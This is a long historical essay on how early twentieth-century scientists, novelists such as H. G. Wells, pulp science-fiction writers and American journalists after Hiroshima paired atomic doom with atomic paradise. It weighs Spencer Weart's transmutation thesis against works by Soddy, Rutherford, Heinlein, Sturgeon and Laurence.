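In May 1915, nine months into the First World War, Soddy told an audience at the Royal Institution that control of atomic energy could give anyone who wanted it "a private sun". Today in Science History quotes the line from his lecture. That November he talked about atomic war in a speech to the Independent Labour Party in Aberdeen on whether physical force was man's servant or his master.

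Soddy's Aberdeen address, which he printed in *Science and Life*, is mostly a lesson about energy. He compared nature to a bank teller who keeps strict accounts and doesn't care whether a deposit comes from muscle or coal. He imagined people of the future plugging themselves into something like a lamp socket and drawing their day's energy from the mains instead of eating dinner. Then he asked his listeners to suppose that someone could release the energy of radioactive materials at any speed. A pound would do the work of 150 tons of coal, which would be "splendid". But a pound could also do the work of 150 tons of dynamite, and he asked them to imagine the war then under way with such an explosive. His figure was cautious, since it implies a ratio of about 336,000 to one, a third of the ratio he had used in 1912.

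Soddy did not think the weapon would frighten people into peace. Some people had wrongly believed that science had already made war impossible, so he concluded that no future invention would end war by itself. This put him at odds with H. G. Wells, who had just published *The World Set Free* (Wells, 1914), a novel in which atomic war shocks the world into a better order. Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that it owed long passages to that book's last chapter. Soddy read and praised the novel, but in Sclove's view he tacitly rejected its happy ending.

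In another talk of 1915, which Sclove quotes, Soddy said that physical science would annihilate people unless society's "moral and spiritual forces" advanced equally, and he saw no sign of this happening. Weart's alchemist becomes a better person through transmutation, whereas Soddy thought people had to become better first or transmutation would kill them.

In 1904, four years before the Glasgow lectures, Soddy described a weapon that could destroy the Earth, and he was still describing the Garden of Eden in the 1920 volume. His texts don't fit neatly with Sclove's account, in which he turned from a prophet of Utopia into a prophet of Armageddon during the war years, or with the historian Kirk Willis's similar account of early optimism giving way to pessimism in British writing on the atom. Soddy's idea of who would cause the disaster changed more clearly. In 1904 it was one man with his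 hand on a lever, in 1909 a race that made a mistake, and in 1915 governments at war.

### Alchemy, religion and the occult

Sclove asked why Soddy foresaw atomic war when other scientists knew the same physics. He argues that Soddy drew on much besides science, including alchemy, religion, fiction and the politics of industrial Glasgow. Soddy's grandfather was a missionary, and his brother became a minister. Soddy grew to hate the Calvinist sermons he heard every week, but he kept a strong sense of duty, and he knew the story of the Fall from childhood. Sclove suggests that the alchemists' serpent may have reminded him of the one in Eden. Sclove thinks Wells's novel then gave Soddy a concrete picture of atomic war, and Soddy saw at first hand how the army used chemistry. The process for taking nitrogen from the air, which Soddy had described in 1912 as industry's answer to the fertiliser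 shortage, was now supplying explosives.

Sclove's argument from verb tense is less convincing than some of his others. He notices that the Eden chapter shifts between past and present tense, and wonders whether Soddy had for a while become "psychologically unhinged in time". But the tense also shifts in the opening chapter, where Soddy is only introducing radioactivity. Soddy says in the preface that he had rewritten his lectures, and careless rewriting would explain the shifts.

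Trenn (1979), in *The Central Role of Energy in Soddy's Holistic and Critical Approach*, gives a simpler account, in which energy was the one concern behind all of Soddy's work, including the later decades he spent on monetary reform, which puzzled other chemists. This fits the texts from 1903 to 1915 well, because Soddy asks in all of them how much energy there is and who controls it, while the serpent and the stone appear only in some.

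In *Modern Alchemy* (2007), the literary scholar Mark Morrisson argues that the occult revival of alchemy and the new science of radioactivity influenced each other. Occultists cited radioactive decay as proof that the alchemists had been right, and chemists borrowed the alchemists' language to explain their work. Some occultists and chemists met at the Alchemical Society, which opened in London in 1912. Its honorary president, John Ferguson, held the chair of chemistry at Glasgow while Soddy was teaching there.

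Morrisson's history makes Weart's thesis more plausible because it shows how an educated person around 1910 could have come across the idea of an alchemy that transforms the soul, but it doesn't show that Soddy adopted that idea. When Soddy used the image of the elixir again in *Science and Life*, he added that he meant it "in a physical sense".

### Rutherford's joke

Rutherford disliked speculation, but one of the most extreme versions of atomic doom came from him. In 1903 he suggested to a colleague that, with the right detonator, a wave of atomic disintegration might run through all matter and turn the globe into helium, leaving "not one stone upon another". The colleague published the remark and called it a nightmare. According to Badash and colleagues, this is how people came to link Rutherford with the saying about a fool in a laboratory.

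Rutherford was joking, but his phrase "not one stone upon another" comes from the Gospels, where Jesus foretells the destruction of the Temple. In the joke, transmutation destroys the world and leaves only a light gas. The joke includes the black stage of the alchemists' pattern but none of the later stages.

Rutherford later told the chemist Arthur Smithells that if the disastrous disintegration he had imagined were possible, it would have happened long ago on a planet as old as the Earth, and that he slept soundly. In 1916 he nevertheless told a public meeting that he hoped nobody would learn to release the atom's energy until people had learned to live in peace.

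Badash and colleagues found many other scientists who connected the hope with the danger:

- Pierre Curie, in his Nobel lecture of 1905, said that radium could be very dangerous in criminal hands, but that new discoveries would bring humanity more good than harm.
- Oliver Lodge, a British physicist, looked forward in 1919 to a fuel without smoke or ash, and accepted that there might be occasional explosions.
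- Arthur Eddington, the astrophysicist, asked in 1920 whether people would use the energy of the stars for their well-being or for their suicide.

The chemist William Ramsay explained in 1911 that radium would be an undreamt-of explosive if it released its energy as fast as gun-cotton does, and a useful source of power if people could control the rate. Anyone who had seen coal burn and gunpowder explode could connect the two possibilities without thinking of the philosopher's stone.

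Francis Aston, who measured the weights of atoms, described both outcomes in his Nobel lecture of 1922. He expected that a researcher who released atomic energy would give humanity powers beyond anything in fiction. In another talk that year, he calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. But in his Nobel lecture he also warned that the reaction might spread to all the hydrogen on Earth. Everyone would die, but the destruction would also create something splendid, because in the version that Today in Science History reproduces, the experiment's success would be visible to the universe "as a new star".

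These examples weaken Sclove's case a little. He is right that no other scientist of the time worked out the social dangers as fully as Soddy did or worried about them for as long. But several others saw that atomic energy could be a blessing or a catastrophe. Alchemy and religion may explain how vividly Soddy described the two futures, but they aren't needed to explain why he connected them.

### Radium as cure and poison

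People could buy radium, unlike atomic energy, and they expected both good and harm from it almost at once. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and whether the alchemists' dream of a lamp that burns for ever was about to come true. In December 1903 The Spectator (1903) wrote of scientific discoveries "which almost make men afraid". *Fifty Years Before the Atom Bomb* reprints a London newspaper report from a month later, in which a scientist in Paris said that a kilogram of radium could kill everyone in the city. They would feel nothing at first, but weeks later their skin would peel and they would go blind. *Radium in War*, a New Zealand newspaper item of 1904, said that radium might blow up arsenals from a great distance, then reported Curie's opinion that its great field would be medicine.

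Radium could both heal and injure because its rays knock electrons off the atoms in living tissue, which damages or kills cells. A doctor could shrink a tumour by placing a small tube of radium against it, but the same tube burned healthy skin. People could therefore see radium as both a cure and a poison without drawing on any ancient image.

The tonics are harder to explain. Companies sold radium water as a source of vigour, and enthusiasts claimed that radium inside the body would strengthen the tissues by constantly bombarding them. Doctors had grounds for caution well before this trade reached its height. Hygienic Gazette's *The Dangers in Radium* (1910) concluded that radium helped in very few conditions, that the injuries were mostly irreparable, and that it had perhaps done "more harm than good". The belief that a glowing metal could restore youth looks very much like the elixir of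 life, and it is the best evidence for Weart in the history of radium. But the belief also had an ordinary source, because physicists had found radioactive gas in the water of famous health spas, and it seemed reasonable to think that the gas had been curing the visitors.

The harm became public through the women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint. From 1917 the US Radium Corporation employed young women for this work at its factory in Orange, New Jersey, and they shaped their brush tips with their lips. Radium behaves like calcium in the body, so it settled in their bones and kept irradiating them from inside. Their teeth fell out, their jaws decayed, and some developed cancer. Five of them sued the company and settled in 1928.

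Eben Byers, a rich Pittsburgh industrialist and former national amateur golf champion, injured his arm in 1927, and a doctor recommended Radithor, a brand of water with radium dissolved in it. Byers felt better and drank well over a thousand bottles. He lost most of his jaw and died in March 1932. After newspapers across the country reported his death, the market for radium drinks collapsed.

The radium water Byers drank as a cure poisoned him, but most people experienced either the hope, as customers did, or the harm, as did factory workers who had not been looking for an elixir. The fear also grew for a reason that has little to do with imagery. The damage took years to appear, so for a long time the sellers of radium water could point to satisfied customers.

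### Waldemar Kaempffert and the hopeful press

Journalists took up the energy of radium as eagerly as its medical uses. Badash and colleagues report that newspapers in the early years said an ounce of radium could drive a fifty-horsepower car around the world. This was reasonable as a claim about the total energy, but radium would take centuries to release it. In 1923 *The Power of the Atom*, a press report on Rutherford's work, quoted the Manchester Guardian's remark that the wasted energy of radioactivity would be enough to "destroy the world" or even bring eternal peace. At the very least, people might push a button instead of working for a living. Rutherford told the interviewer he doubted it.

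The excitement probably peaked in 1932, when John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. One newspaper story promised the "complete abolition of irksome manual labour". Each split nucleus released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. This was the background to Rutherford's statement in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine".

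Rutherford's statement did not discourage Waldemar Kaempffert of the New York Times, a former editor of Popular Science Monthly and one of the best-known science journalists in the United States. A year later, in 1934, he forecast that a single small building would power the whole country. He was writing for people who wanted to know what science would do for them, and his forecast, as Weart reports it, contains no ruin. It treats cheap gold, the alchemists' goal, as only a by-product. Soddy had reached the same conclusion in 1912, that once people could get energy out of atoms, gold would be little more than a waste product.

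## What did science fiction do with the pair, from Wells to the Cold War?

Gold is also a waste product in *The World Set Free*, which Wells wrote in 1913. In the novel, a chemist named Holsten learns to speed up radioactive decay in 1933. He makes a speck of bismuth explode, which leaves him with a blistered chest and an injured finger, and after another year's work he finds that the final product is gold. The newspapers report excitedly on the gold and the alchemists' old dream, while Holsten worries about the energy. The day after the bismuth experiment, he walks among the Sunday crowds on Hampstead Heath and feels like an imbecile who has given a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery.

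This novel is one of the best tests of Spencer Weart's thesis, because in it atomic energy both ruins the world and perfects it. But the thesis holds only if the ruin brings about the perfection.

### Cheap power, then war

Engineers need twenty years to turn Holsten's discovery into an engine. In 1953 atomic engines start to replace steam in power stations, and soon a car can travel thirty-seven miles for a penny. The rich buy private aircraft. But coal mines and oil companies lose value, the new machines put millions of people out of work, and the gold the engines produce undermines the currencies that depend on it. In 1955 the American suicide rate is four times the previous record. Wells blames the governments of the time, which have no plan for sharing wealth that could provide enough for everyone.

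Abundance therefore causes the novel's first disaster, before anyone has made a bomb. Wells tells much of it through Frederick Barnet, a young Londoner whose memoir the narrator quotes. Barnet's father loses the family's money and kills himself. Barnet tramps the roads and sleeps in workhouses until the army calls him up.

Wells's narrator finds the motives for the war hard to understand and tedious to follow, and blames the rivalry of sovereign states, which is centuries older than Holsten. Atomic energy provides the weapon, and unemployment only makes men readier to fight. Barnet, for one, is relieved to have something definite to do.

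Wells's weapon is a black ball two feet across, filled with an invented element called Carolinum. An airman bites through a stud to let in air, which starts a reaction in the outer layer, and heaves the ball over the side of his aircraft. The reaction spreads inwards as the bomb burrows into the ground, where it keeps exploding like a small volcano. Such bombs destroy the Allied headquarters in Paris and the centre of Berlin, then break the sea dykes of Holland. By the spring of 1959, they are burning in nearly two hundred places. *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914), a review in Scientific American, says Wells presented the device so definitely that he "almost convinces one it exists".

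Wells gives Carolinum a half-life of seventeen days, so after a year it should have only about a three-millionth of its original power. Yet his craters are still thundering decades later, and he calls their fires "unquenchable", a word English Bibles use of hellfire. The bombs ignite gradually from the surface inward, which would prolong the burning somewhat, and Wells needed the old capitals to stay closed for his plot. But the fires still last much longer than his own physics allowed, which is slight evidence that he had an older image in mind.

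### The assembly at Brissago

The recovery begins with Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, who is convinced that only a single world government can end war. He persuades the world's leaders to meet in a mountain meadow above Brissago, on Lake Maggiore. Ninety-three people come, including nine monarchs, the presidents of four republics and the elderly Holsten. The young King Egbert of England presides. He gives up his crown, the others follow, and together they proclaim a world republic and take control of all the Carolinum. A Balkan king tries to bomb the assembly and fails. The assembly's airmen later shoot him in a barn, where he is hiding his remaining bombs under hay.

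At first the new council only wants to feed people and restore the old economy. It can't restore the economy because money has collapsed, so it houses and feeds everyone without asking for work in return. Its refugee camps grow into towns, and the committee that plans them becomes the real government of the world. The council bases a new currency on units of energy. Eventually less than one per cent of the population grows all the food, and most people are artists of some kind.

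The last chapter is about Marcus Karenin, a disabled Russian who has reformed the world's schools but did not lead the rebuilding. His teachers' first duty is to train children out of selfishness. As he waits for an operation that will probably kill him, he and his surgeon discuss longer lives, shorter sleep, control over heredity and journeys into space. Wells's paradise thus includes long life and moral improvement, which the amount of energy in atoms doesn't explain.

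### Was the war the means to the paradise?

Karenin tells his young visitors he supposes the bombs "were necessary", since nothing less violent could have freed the world from its old organisations. The narrator takes a similar view of what the catastrophe did to people's minds. Using a word from "the old-fashioned chemists", he says that men "were made nascent". Chemists used "nascent" for an element that had just broken out of a compound and was unusually ready to form a new one. King Egbert says the old world is in the melting pot. Both images closely resemble the alchemists' black stage.

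Elsewhere the narrator disagrees with Karenin and says that people already had everything they needed to satisfy human wants before the war. Even without the bombs, he says, responsible people would have had to reorganise the world, perhaps over centuries, and the bombs "did but accentuate and dramatise" a problem that was already growing. He also says that the shock left people ready for new associations "for good or evil", and that the Balkan king might have led them back to the old evils if his bombs had reached Brissago.

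These passages are compatible if abundance is one part of the paradise and peace and fair shares are another. The abundance comes from the engines, which are running five years before the war, so the war does not cause it. But states, lawyers and owners keep that abundance from most people, and in the plot the war sweeps them away. The war is therefore the means to peace and fair shares, though the narrator thinks people could have reached both more slowly without it. This plot is much closer to transmutation than the story in Frederick Soddy's book, which inspired the novel. In Soddy's story, a garden comes first and its ruin improves nothing.

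By 1921 Wells had seen a world war that did not lead to a world republic. He now doubted that the paradise would come, though he still assumed that reaching it would involve violence. In a preface written that year, he said that he had imagined "a sort of epidemic of sanity" among rulers, and that the world had got a feeble League of Nations instead. He thought the disaster had perhaps not been vast or swift enough to cause the necessary moral shock. He admitted that he was hopeful by temperament but could see few grounds for hope. He thought organised labour was the only movement capable of world government, and it would have to go through a revolution that might be very bloody and might fail.

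### What Leo Szilard took from the novel

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked in Berlin, met Wells in 1929 and read *The World Set Free* in 1932. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, counts Wells among the influential people Szilard cultivated and says Szilard's deepest ambition was somehow to save the world. Szilard later said it had not occurred to him at the time that the novel might be a prophecy.

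Leo Szilard left Germany around the beginning of April 1933. That autumn, while he was walking in London and thinking about Rutherford's remark that atomic power was moonshine, it occurred to him that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 but did not want it to become public. He knew what a chain reaction would mean, he explained, "because I had read H.G. Wells".

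Weart's boldest claim is that images have changed the course of events, and the evidence for it is usually indirect. Here, the physicist Szilard names the novel that influenced a particular decision. But his explanation concerns the danger of a bomb and doesn't suggest that he expected a better world to follow the destruction. Having just escaped the Nazis, he had good reason to hide an idea that could lead to a bomb, and his secrecy was an attempt to prevent the war that Karenin thought necessary.

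### Villains who want only the end

Robert Cromie, a novelist from Belfast, published *The Crack of Doom* in 1895, the year before Becquerel discovered radioactivity. Its villain, Herbert Brande, leads a secret society and has learned how to release the energy in matter. He thinks the universe is so cruel that it would be better to destroy the world. The narrator saves the world by secretly altering Brande's formula.

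Brande claims that one grain of matter holds enough energy to raise a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles. That is about 3 × 10¹² joules, roughly what the ordinary formula for kinetic energy gives for a grain travelling at the speed of light. Samuel Tolver Preston, an English engineer, had published almost the same comparison in 1875 in a book on the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. Cromie's number therefore seems to come from physics rather than alchemy. His novel supports Weart's modest claim that the images are older than nuclear science, but not the claim that doom and paradise belong together, because nobody in it plans to light a city with this energy or expects a better world after the explosion.

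*The Pallid Giant*, a 1927 novel by the American writer Pierrepoint B. Noyes, is about a lost race that destroys itself. Its central question, quoted in Lynskey's *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, is what would happen to people who gained unlimited power to destroy before they had the moral inhibitions to hold back. Soddy had given his audiences much the same warning in 1915, and his 1909 story also had a vanished race. Noyes kept the race and the disaster, but his question leaves out Soddy's vision of paradise.

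J. B. Priestley's *The Doomsday Men* came out in 1938, before anyone had announced the discovery of fission. Three brothers meet in the Californian desert to destroy all life on Earth. One is a physicist who has the means, another is a millionaire who pays for it, and the third preaches to a sect that is waiting for the Last Judgement. Priestley connects an old religious idea to laboratory science more openly than Cromie does. Yet he uses only the judgement from the Book of Revelation, not the new heaven and new earth that follow it. The brothers want the world to end because they believe it isn't worth continuing, and the heroes save it without changing it.

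### Reactors and dust in the pulp magazines

Writers for the American pulp magazines had long used atomic energy for whatever their plots required. Berger (1979), in *Nuclear Energy*, argues that it was a metaphor for unlimited power. Einstein's physics ruled out travel faster than light, which was a problem for stories about other galaxies. E. E. Smith, in "The Skylark of Space" (1928), got around this by drawing on the enormous energy in matter. Berger calls the effect nearly magical, but he traces it to the needs of adventure stories and a belief that technology drives all social change, without invoking alchemy.

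John W. Campbell's story "Atomic Power" (1934) is one of the clearest cases of doom and salvation coming from the same source. Campbell, who had trained as a physicist, published it under the name Don A. Stuart. In the story, our solar system turns out to be a single atom in a larger universe, where the inhabitants' nuclear experiments threaten to destroy the Earth. The hero discovers atomic power himself and uses it to save everyone. The rescue prevents the catastrophe rather than resulting from it.

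Campbell became editor of *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1937 and asked his writers for stories that developed real science. Robert Heinlein's "Blowups Happen" appeared there in September 1940. In it, engineers at a nuclear power plant work under terrible strain because any mistake might be disastrous, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *nuclear energy* entry notes. In Berger's account, scientists learn that an explosion could end all life on Earth, but the company refuses to act until the scientists win over the President and threaten it with a smear campaign. Two technicians have meanwhile found a way to put the reactor into orbit. The useful power and the danger come from the same machine, but Heinlein's solution is to move it further away. An engineer would treat a gasworks in the same way, and we can explain the story without any older image.

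Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory", of May 1941, is closer to Wells. The weapon is radioactive dust, which poisons even food and water. Nobody can defend against it, and every industrial country will soon be able to make it. The danger forces a political revolution, as it does at Brissago, but the result is a worldwide American military dictatorship, whose leader dislikes what he has to do. Heinlein accepted Wells's argument that such a weapon makes independent states impossible. He left out Wells's plenty and change of heart, and in his title he called the solution unsatisfactory.

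Isaac Asimov separated doom from paradise altogether. In the Foundation stories, which he began publishing in 1942, a galactic empire is falling apart and its outer planets have sunk into feudalism. A small colony of scientists, the Foundation, still has atomic power. It gives the technology to its neighbours as a religion, with trained "priests" who can curse a disobedient planet and then switch off its power. Later its traders sell atomic tools instead, and one of them says that such a tool is dangerous, "but so is a buzz saw".

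The empire in these stories collapses without an atomic war, leaving planets without atomic power, and Asimov measures civilisation by whether people have that power. Soddy had feared the same lack of energy in 1912. Asimov's priests also show that a writer could use the imagery of magic without believing in it. The Foundation's leaders and the reader know that the miracles are engineering, but the people who kneel to the priests do not know this.

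Clifford Simak's "Lobby" (April 1944) comes nearest to pure hope. In the story, corrupt electricity companies use violence to stop the development of atomic power. The hero, who works for a young world government, wants cheap power for everyone and expects trained men of science to replace politicians in another hundred years. Simak imagines Wells's world republic arising from cheap electricity and good administration instead of war.

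### Pride and fear after Hiroshima

The bomb made science fiction respectable. According to *The Triumph of Prophecy* (Berger, 1976), magazines such as *Collier's* began to buy stories from writers who had previously sold only to the pulps, and more of these writers could live on their work. Security officers had already visited Campbell over Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" (1944), which described an atomic bomb too accurately. After the war, readers congratulated themselves in his letters column. The writer Chandler Davis complained in 1946 that fans cared less about the danger to their lives than about Heinlein having predicted it.

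Many of the writers were unhappy as well as proud. Asimov said in 1969 that he would rather have been thought a "nut" all his life than gain respect and live under a permanent threat of nuclear war. In his first editorial after Hiroshima, in November 1945, Campbell wrote that a civilisation based on a balance between big powers was dead. He found comfort in the hope that scientists would soon invent a force field that could withstand an atomic bomb, rather than in reactors or gardens. With such a force field, people might not need to change very much.

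Theodore Sturgeon moved from hope to fear in a few months. In December 1945 *Astounding* printed a letter from him celebrating the ways nuclear power could change the world. By April 1946 it had published his story "Memorial". Its hero, Grenfell, plans a huge explosion in the desert to leave a permanent radioactive pit as a warning against nuclear war. The United States mistakes the explosion for an attack and retaliates, starting a war that kills everything on Earth.

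"Memorial" reads like a reply to *The World Set Free*, whether or not Sturgeon meant it as one. Wells thought a terrible enough demonstration would shock rulers into wisdom. Grenfell believes this too, but his demonstration destroys the world because the armed forces respond to it as they have prepared to. Philip Wylie went further in "Blunder" (1946), in which a scientist's experiment destroys the planet itself after secrecy has prevented scientists in other countries from checking his figures.

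Berger finds a paradox in these years. Campbell wanted realistic stories about the near future, and most of his writers were inclined to celebrate new technology, but they kept arriving at disaster when they worked out the probable consequences of nuclear weapons. Davis's "Nightmare" (May 1946) follows civil-defence workers who search New York for smuggled bomb parts. Davis compares the country to a truck speeding without brakes down a narrowing mountain road. The hopeful image faded quickly once writers started to reason about actual bombs, which would be odd if they had simply inherited a pair of images.

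Their solutions were mostly gadgets. In George O. Smith's "The Answer" (February 1947), the Secretary General of the United Nations organises a flood of letters to a dictator on paper that contains plutonium. The dictator's clerks file the letters together until there is enough plutonium in one place to explode. In "The Perfect Weapon" (1950), Poul Anderson imagines a device that destroys only paper, on the theory that a dictatorship can't survive without its files. Berger sees a deep distrust of politics in both stories. In L. Ron Hubbard's gloomier "The End Is Not Yet" (1947), rebel scientists overthrow a conspiracy of bankers, then realise that their own government will be just as bad. These writers still imagined clever individuals with great powers, but few expected a better society to follow.

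In The Johns Hopkins Magazine (1977), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg offered a more ordinary reason for the mood. He argued that many themes of post-war science fiction came from the scientific community, whose members were in a contradictory position, and that the stories turned the scientists' dilemmas into everyone's. On this view, Grenfell is a portrait of the men who had built the bomb and then tried to warn the public about it. A writer could have found that situation in the newspapers and taken Grenfell's character from the older pulps. He resembles the magicians in Weart's account, and Berger himself calls the ending of "Memorial" a throwback to the pulps' mad scientists.

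### Monks, mutants and giant ants

Even in stories about nuclear war, the human race usually survives. Brians (2016) writes in *Nuclear Holocausts* that the apocalypse is "often rumored but seldom portrayed", and most authors preferred to portray the collapse of civilisation and a new dark age. Such stories are older than the bomb. They leave room for renewal, so they are a good place to look for transmutation.

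The best known is Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1960). Miller had flown in the bombing of the abbey of Monte Cassino in the Second World War. In his novel, a nuclear war destroys twentieth-century civilization, and the survivors kill scientists and burn books in revenge. An order of monks in the American desert copies the remaining scientific papers, which nobody understands for centuries. In the second part, one of the monks builds an electric lamp. By the third, people have spaceships and nuclear weapons again, and fight another nuclear war while a few monks leave for a colony around another star.

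Doom and recovery alternate in Miller's novel, and both depend on the same knowledge. This resembles Soddy's lost race more than Wells's republic, because each civilisation regains the power to destroy itself without becoming any wiser. One episode does resemble transmutation, because destruction brings forth something pure. As the bombs fall, an old woman's second head, which has been asleep all her life, wakes young and innocent, and her own head begins to die. But Miller was a Catholic convert and wrote the scene in the language of original sin and the sacraments, so its source is more likely to be Christian than alchemical.

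Other writers used mutants to link nuclear war with magic. Brians lists Edward S. Aarons's "The Makers of Destiny" (1959), which is set long after a ten-day atomic war. Mutants have gained psychic powers, but society has gone back to witch hunts and persecutes them as sorcerers.

In films, the mutants were usually animals. *Them!* (1954) opens with a small girl wandering through the New Mexico desert, too shocked to speak. Ants the size of cars have killed her family. An elderly entomologist works out that radiation from the first atomic test in 1945 mutated them, and fears that this fulfils a biblical prophecy that beasts will rule the earth. The army burns the last nest in the storm drains of Los Angeles. In the final scene, the entomologist says that when man entered the atomic age he opened the door to "a new world", and that nobody can predict what people will find there.

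The ants in *Them!* belong with Weart's monstrous creatures, but nobody built them to serve anyone, so they lack the hopeful side that he finds in the robot or the golem. The film's "new world" also holds no promise, and its happy ending is the destruction of the ants that radiation produced. Audiences who wanted the hopeful atom had to look elsewhere, for instance to Walt Disney's film about it a few years later.

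### How much of the fiction fits the thesis?

*The World Set Free* fits the one-image thesis best, because atomic war there dissolves the old society and lets a better one form. Miller's awakening head is a second example, though on a much smaller scale and in a novel where history otherwise repeats itself. In "Atomic Power" and "Blowups Happen", danger and benefit come from the same energy, but the characters do well only because they avoid the disaster. Most of the other stories have either doom without paradise, as in Cromie, Priestley, Sturgeon and *Them!*, or hope without atomic war, as in Simak and Asimov.

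A dozen works are too few to show how common each pattern was. *Nuclear Holocausts* covers more than fourteen hundred items, but English-language authors seldom published more than two dozen stories, novels and plays about nuclear war in a year, and most of these had few readers. Still, if transmutation imagery had shaped how people thought about the atom, writers who could invent any ending should have been especially likely to use the whole pattern. They seldom did, and Wells is the main exception.

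Wells also used the pattern in the film *Things to Come* (1936), for which he wrote the script. It begins with a long war and an epidemic that leave no government above the level of the village. Airmen then impose order, and their descendants live in a gleaming white city. As Berger points out, the film contains no nuclear weapons. Wells could tell the story of ruin followed by a perfected world with bombers and disease as easily as with Carolinum. Weart might take this as proof of how old and adaptable the image is, but an image that works equally well with bombers can't explain why people expected so much from the atom in particular.

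## What did American media do with the pair after Hiroshima?

Most Americans learned on 6 August 1945 that atomic energy was real. According to its magazine, NBC Transmitter, NBC interrupted Fred Waring's programme at 11.17 that morning for a newsreader in Washington to read President Truman's announcement. That evening David Dietz, science editor of the Scripps-Howard newspapers, took over the usual commentator's slot. Unlike novelists, who could invent any ending they liked, journalists had to explain a weapon they barely understood and guess at its consequences.

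Over the next fifteen years, American reporters, officials and film-makers connected the danger and the promise in four main ways:

- At a crossroads, people must choose between ruin and plenty.
- A powerful servant works for its master but may turn on him.
- God has given people atomic energy on condition that they use it well.
- An old world dies, and a better one is born from its death.

Only the last of these is transmutation in Spencer Weart's sense, in which the ruin brings about the paradise. It is also the rarest. Among the documents discussed here, a speech by Truman and a book review by the reporter William L. Laurence come close, but neither contains the whole pattern.

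### The first week

Truman said that the force from which the sun draws its power "has been loosed" against Japan. According to a newspaper report preserved in Baltimore Nonviolence Center's *On This Day First Atomic Bomb Dropped* (2010), the War Department also called the weapon the "Cosmic Bomb". Truman's comparison with the sun was inexact, since the sun runs on fusion and the bomb used fission, but it made the new weapon sound like one of the basic forces of nature.

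Truman was more careful about the future, presenting a choice between doom and paradise but saying very little about the paradise. He said that atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water, but could not yet compete with them. Truman (1945) ended *White House Press Release on Hiroshima* by explaining that the government would keep the technical details secret while it looked for ways to protect the world from "the danger of sudden destruction". He promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power, and to recommend how it could help keep the peace.

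In the week after Hiroshima, American newspapers relied almost entirely on stories that Laurence had written for the Army to release. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Week of the Atom Bomb*, collected 38 front pages from that week and found nearly the same stories under different headlines. Little independent reporting appeared before 12 August, when the government published the Smyth Report, its technical history of the project. The repetition of a phrase across the country that week is therefore poor evidence that many people had thought of it.

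Headlines and drawings are better evidence, because editors chose their own. On 9 August, three days after Hiroshima, a paper in Indiana, Pennsylvania, printed a map of Japan with five circled areas and explained that a thousand bombs in each would destroy virtually all life there. The same day, the *Kingsport Times*, a small-town Tennessee paper, pictured New York as the target, with a bomb exploding under the Empire State Building. Wellerstein finds exaltation and anxiety thoroughly mixed in these pages and warns against reducing them to one national mood.

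Radio speakers also went beyond the official text. One broadcaster, whom Weart quotes, said on the day of the attack, "For all we know we have created a Frankenstein." In that story a creature turns on its maker, and there is no rebirth. On 12 August the University of Chicago's Round Table discussed the bomb on air. The recording in Past Daily's *The Atomic Bomb* includes the fear that people might not be able to control what they had released. Norman Cousins wrote in a *Saturday Review* editorial that a fear of irrational death had burst out of the subconscious and filled the mind with "primordial apprehensions". Cousins believed, as Weart later would, that the bomb had woken something old, but he thought it was a fear without any matching hope.

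The hopes had a more recent history. In July 1940 *Collier's* published "Fast New World" by R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. Langer promised that uranium would make the good life so cheap that class distinctions would disappear, and that war would become obsolete because there would be no scarce goods to fight over. His argument may be naive, but it does not depend on alchemy. Farrell (1995), in *Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War*, connects Langer's promises with the 1939 New York World's Fair, whose theme was "Building the World of Tomorrow", and with advertising in a country where one worker in ten was still unemployed.

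Truman came closest to a story of rebirth in his Navy Day speech in New York that October. WNYC's *60 Years Late, an Untold Story* plays a recording in which he says the bombs "must be made a signal" for a new era of friendship among peaceful nations, and not for "the old process of falling apart". Destruction comes before a better world in this account, but "must be made" implies that the bombs had so far created only the opportunity and that the new era depended on what governments did next.

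### William Laurence's two jobs

Laurence was a Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter for *The New York Times* when he started working for the War Department in 1945. Stauber and Rampton (1995), in *Spinning the Bomb*, a critical history of nuclear public relations, report that publicity men at a New York club suggested him to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who had sought their advice. The *Times* gave him leave. Farrell dates Laurence's first work on a presidential announcement to 17 May, two months before the first bomb test. Laurence also wrote the cover story for that test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico. According to The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*, the story given to people who had seen the flash was that an old ammunition dump had blown up.

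On 9 August Laurence flew with the mission to Nagasaki. The *Times* printed his account a month later, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *The New York Times, by William Leonard Laurence* reproduces it with the paper's note that he was a special consultant to the Manhattan Engineer District, the War Department's bomb project. Attentive readers could therefore tell that he worked for both, but not how much he profited from it. History News Network's *A Star Times Reporter was Paid by Government Agencies He Covered* summarises his biographer Vincent Kiernan's findings that the Manhattan Project and the Army surgeon general paid Laurence during the war, on top of his newspaper salary. Wellerstein calls him "willingly complicit in the government's propaganda project".

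His employers' interests can explain why Laurence wrote about the bomb as a triumph, but not how he described it. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* quotes him describing Trinity as the finale of a symphony, "full of great promise and great foreboding". An Army publicist had no obvious need for the foreboding. Elsewhere Laurence said he felt as if he had been present at the Creation, when the Lord said "Let there be light". Today in Science History reproduces a passage from the *Times* of 26 September 1945 in which he wrote of "a light not of this world" rising from the bowels of the earth.

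The Creation is not a transmutation, however, because in Genesis God makes the world out of a formless void without first destroying an earlier one. Laurence therefore combined terror with a beginning but left out the death that should come between them.

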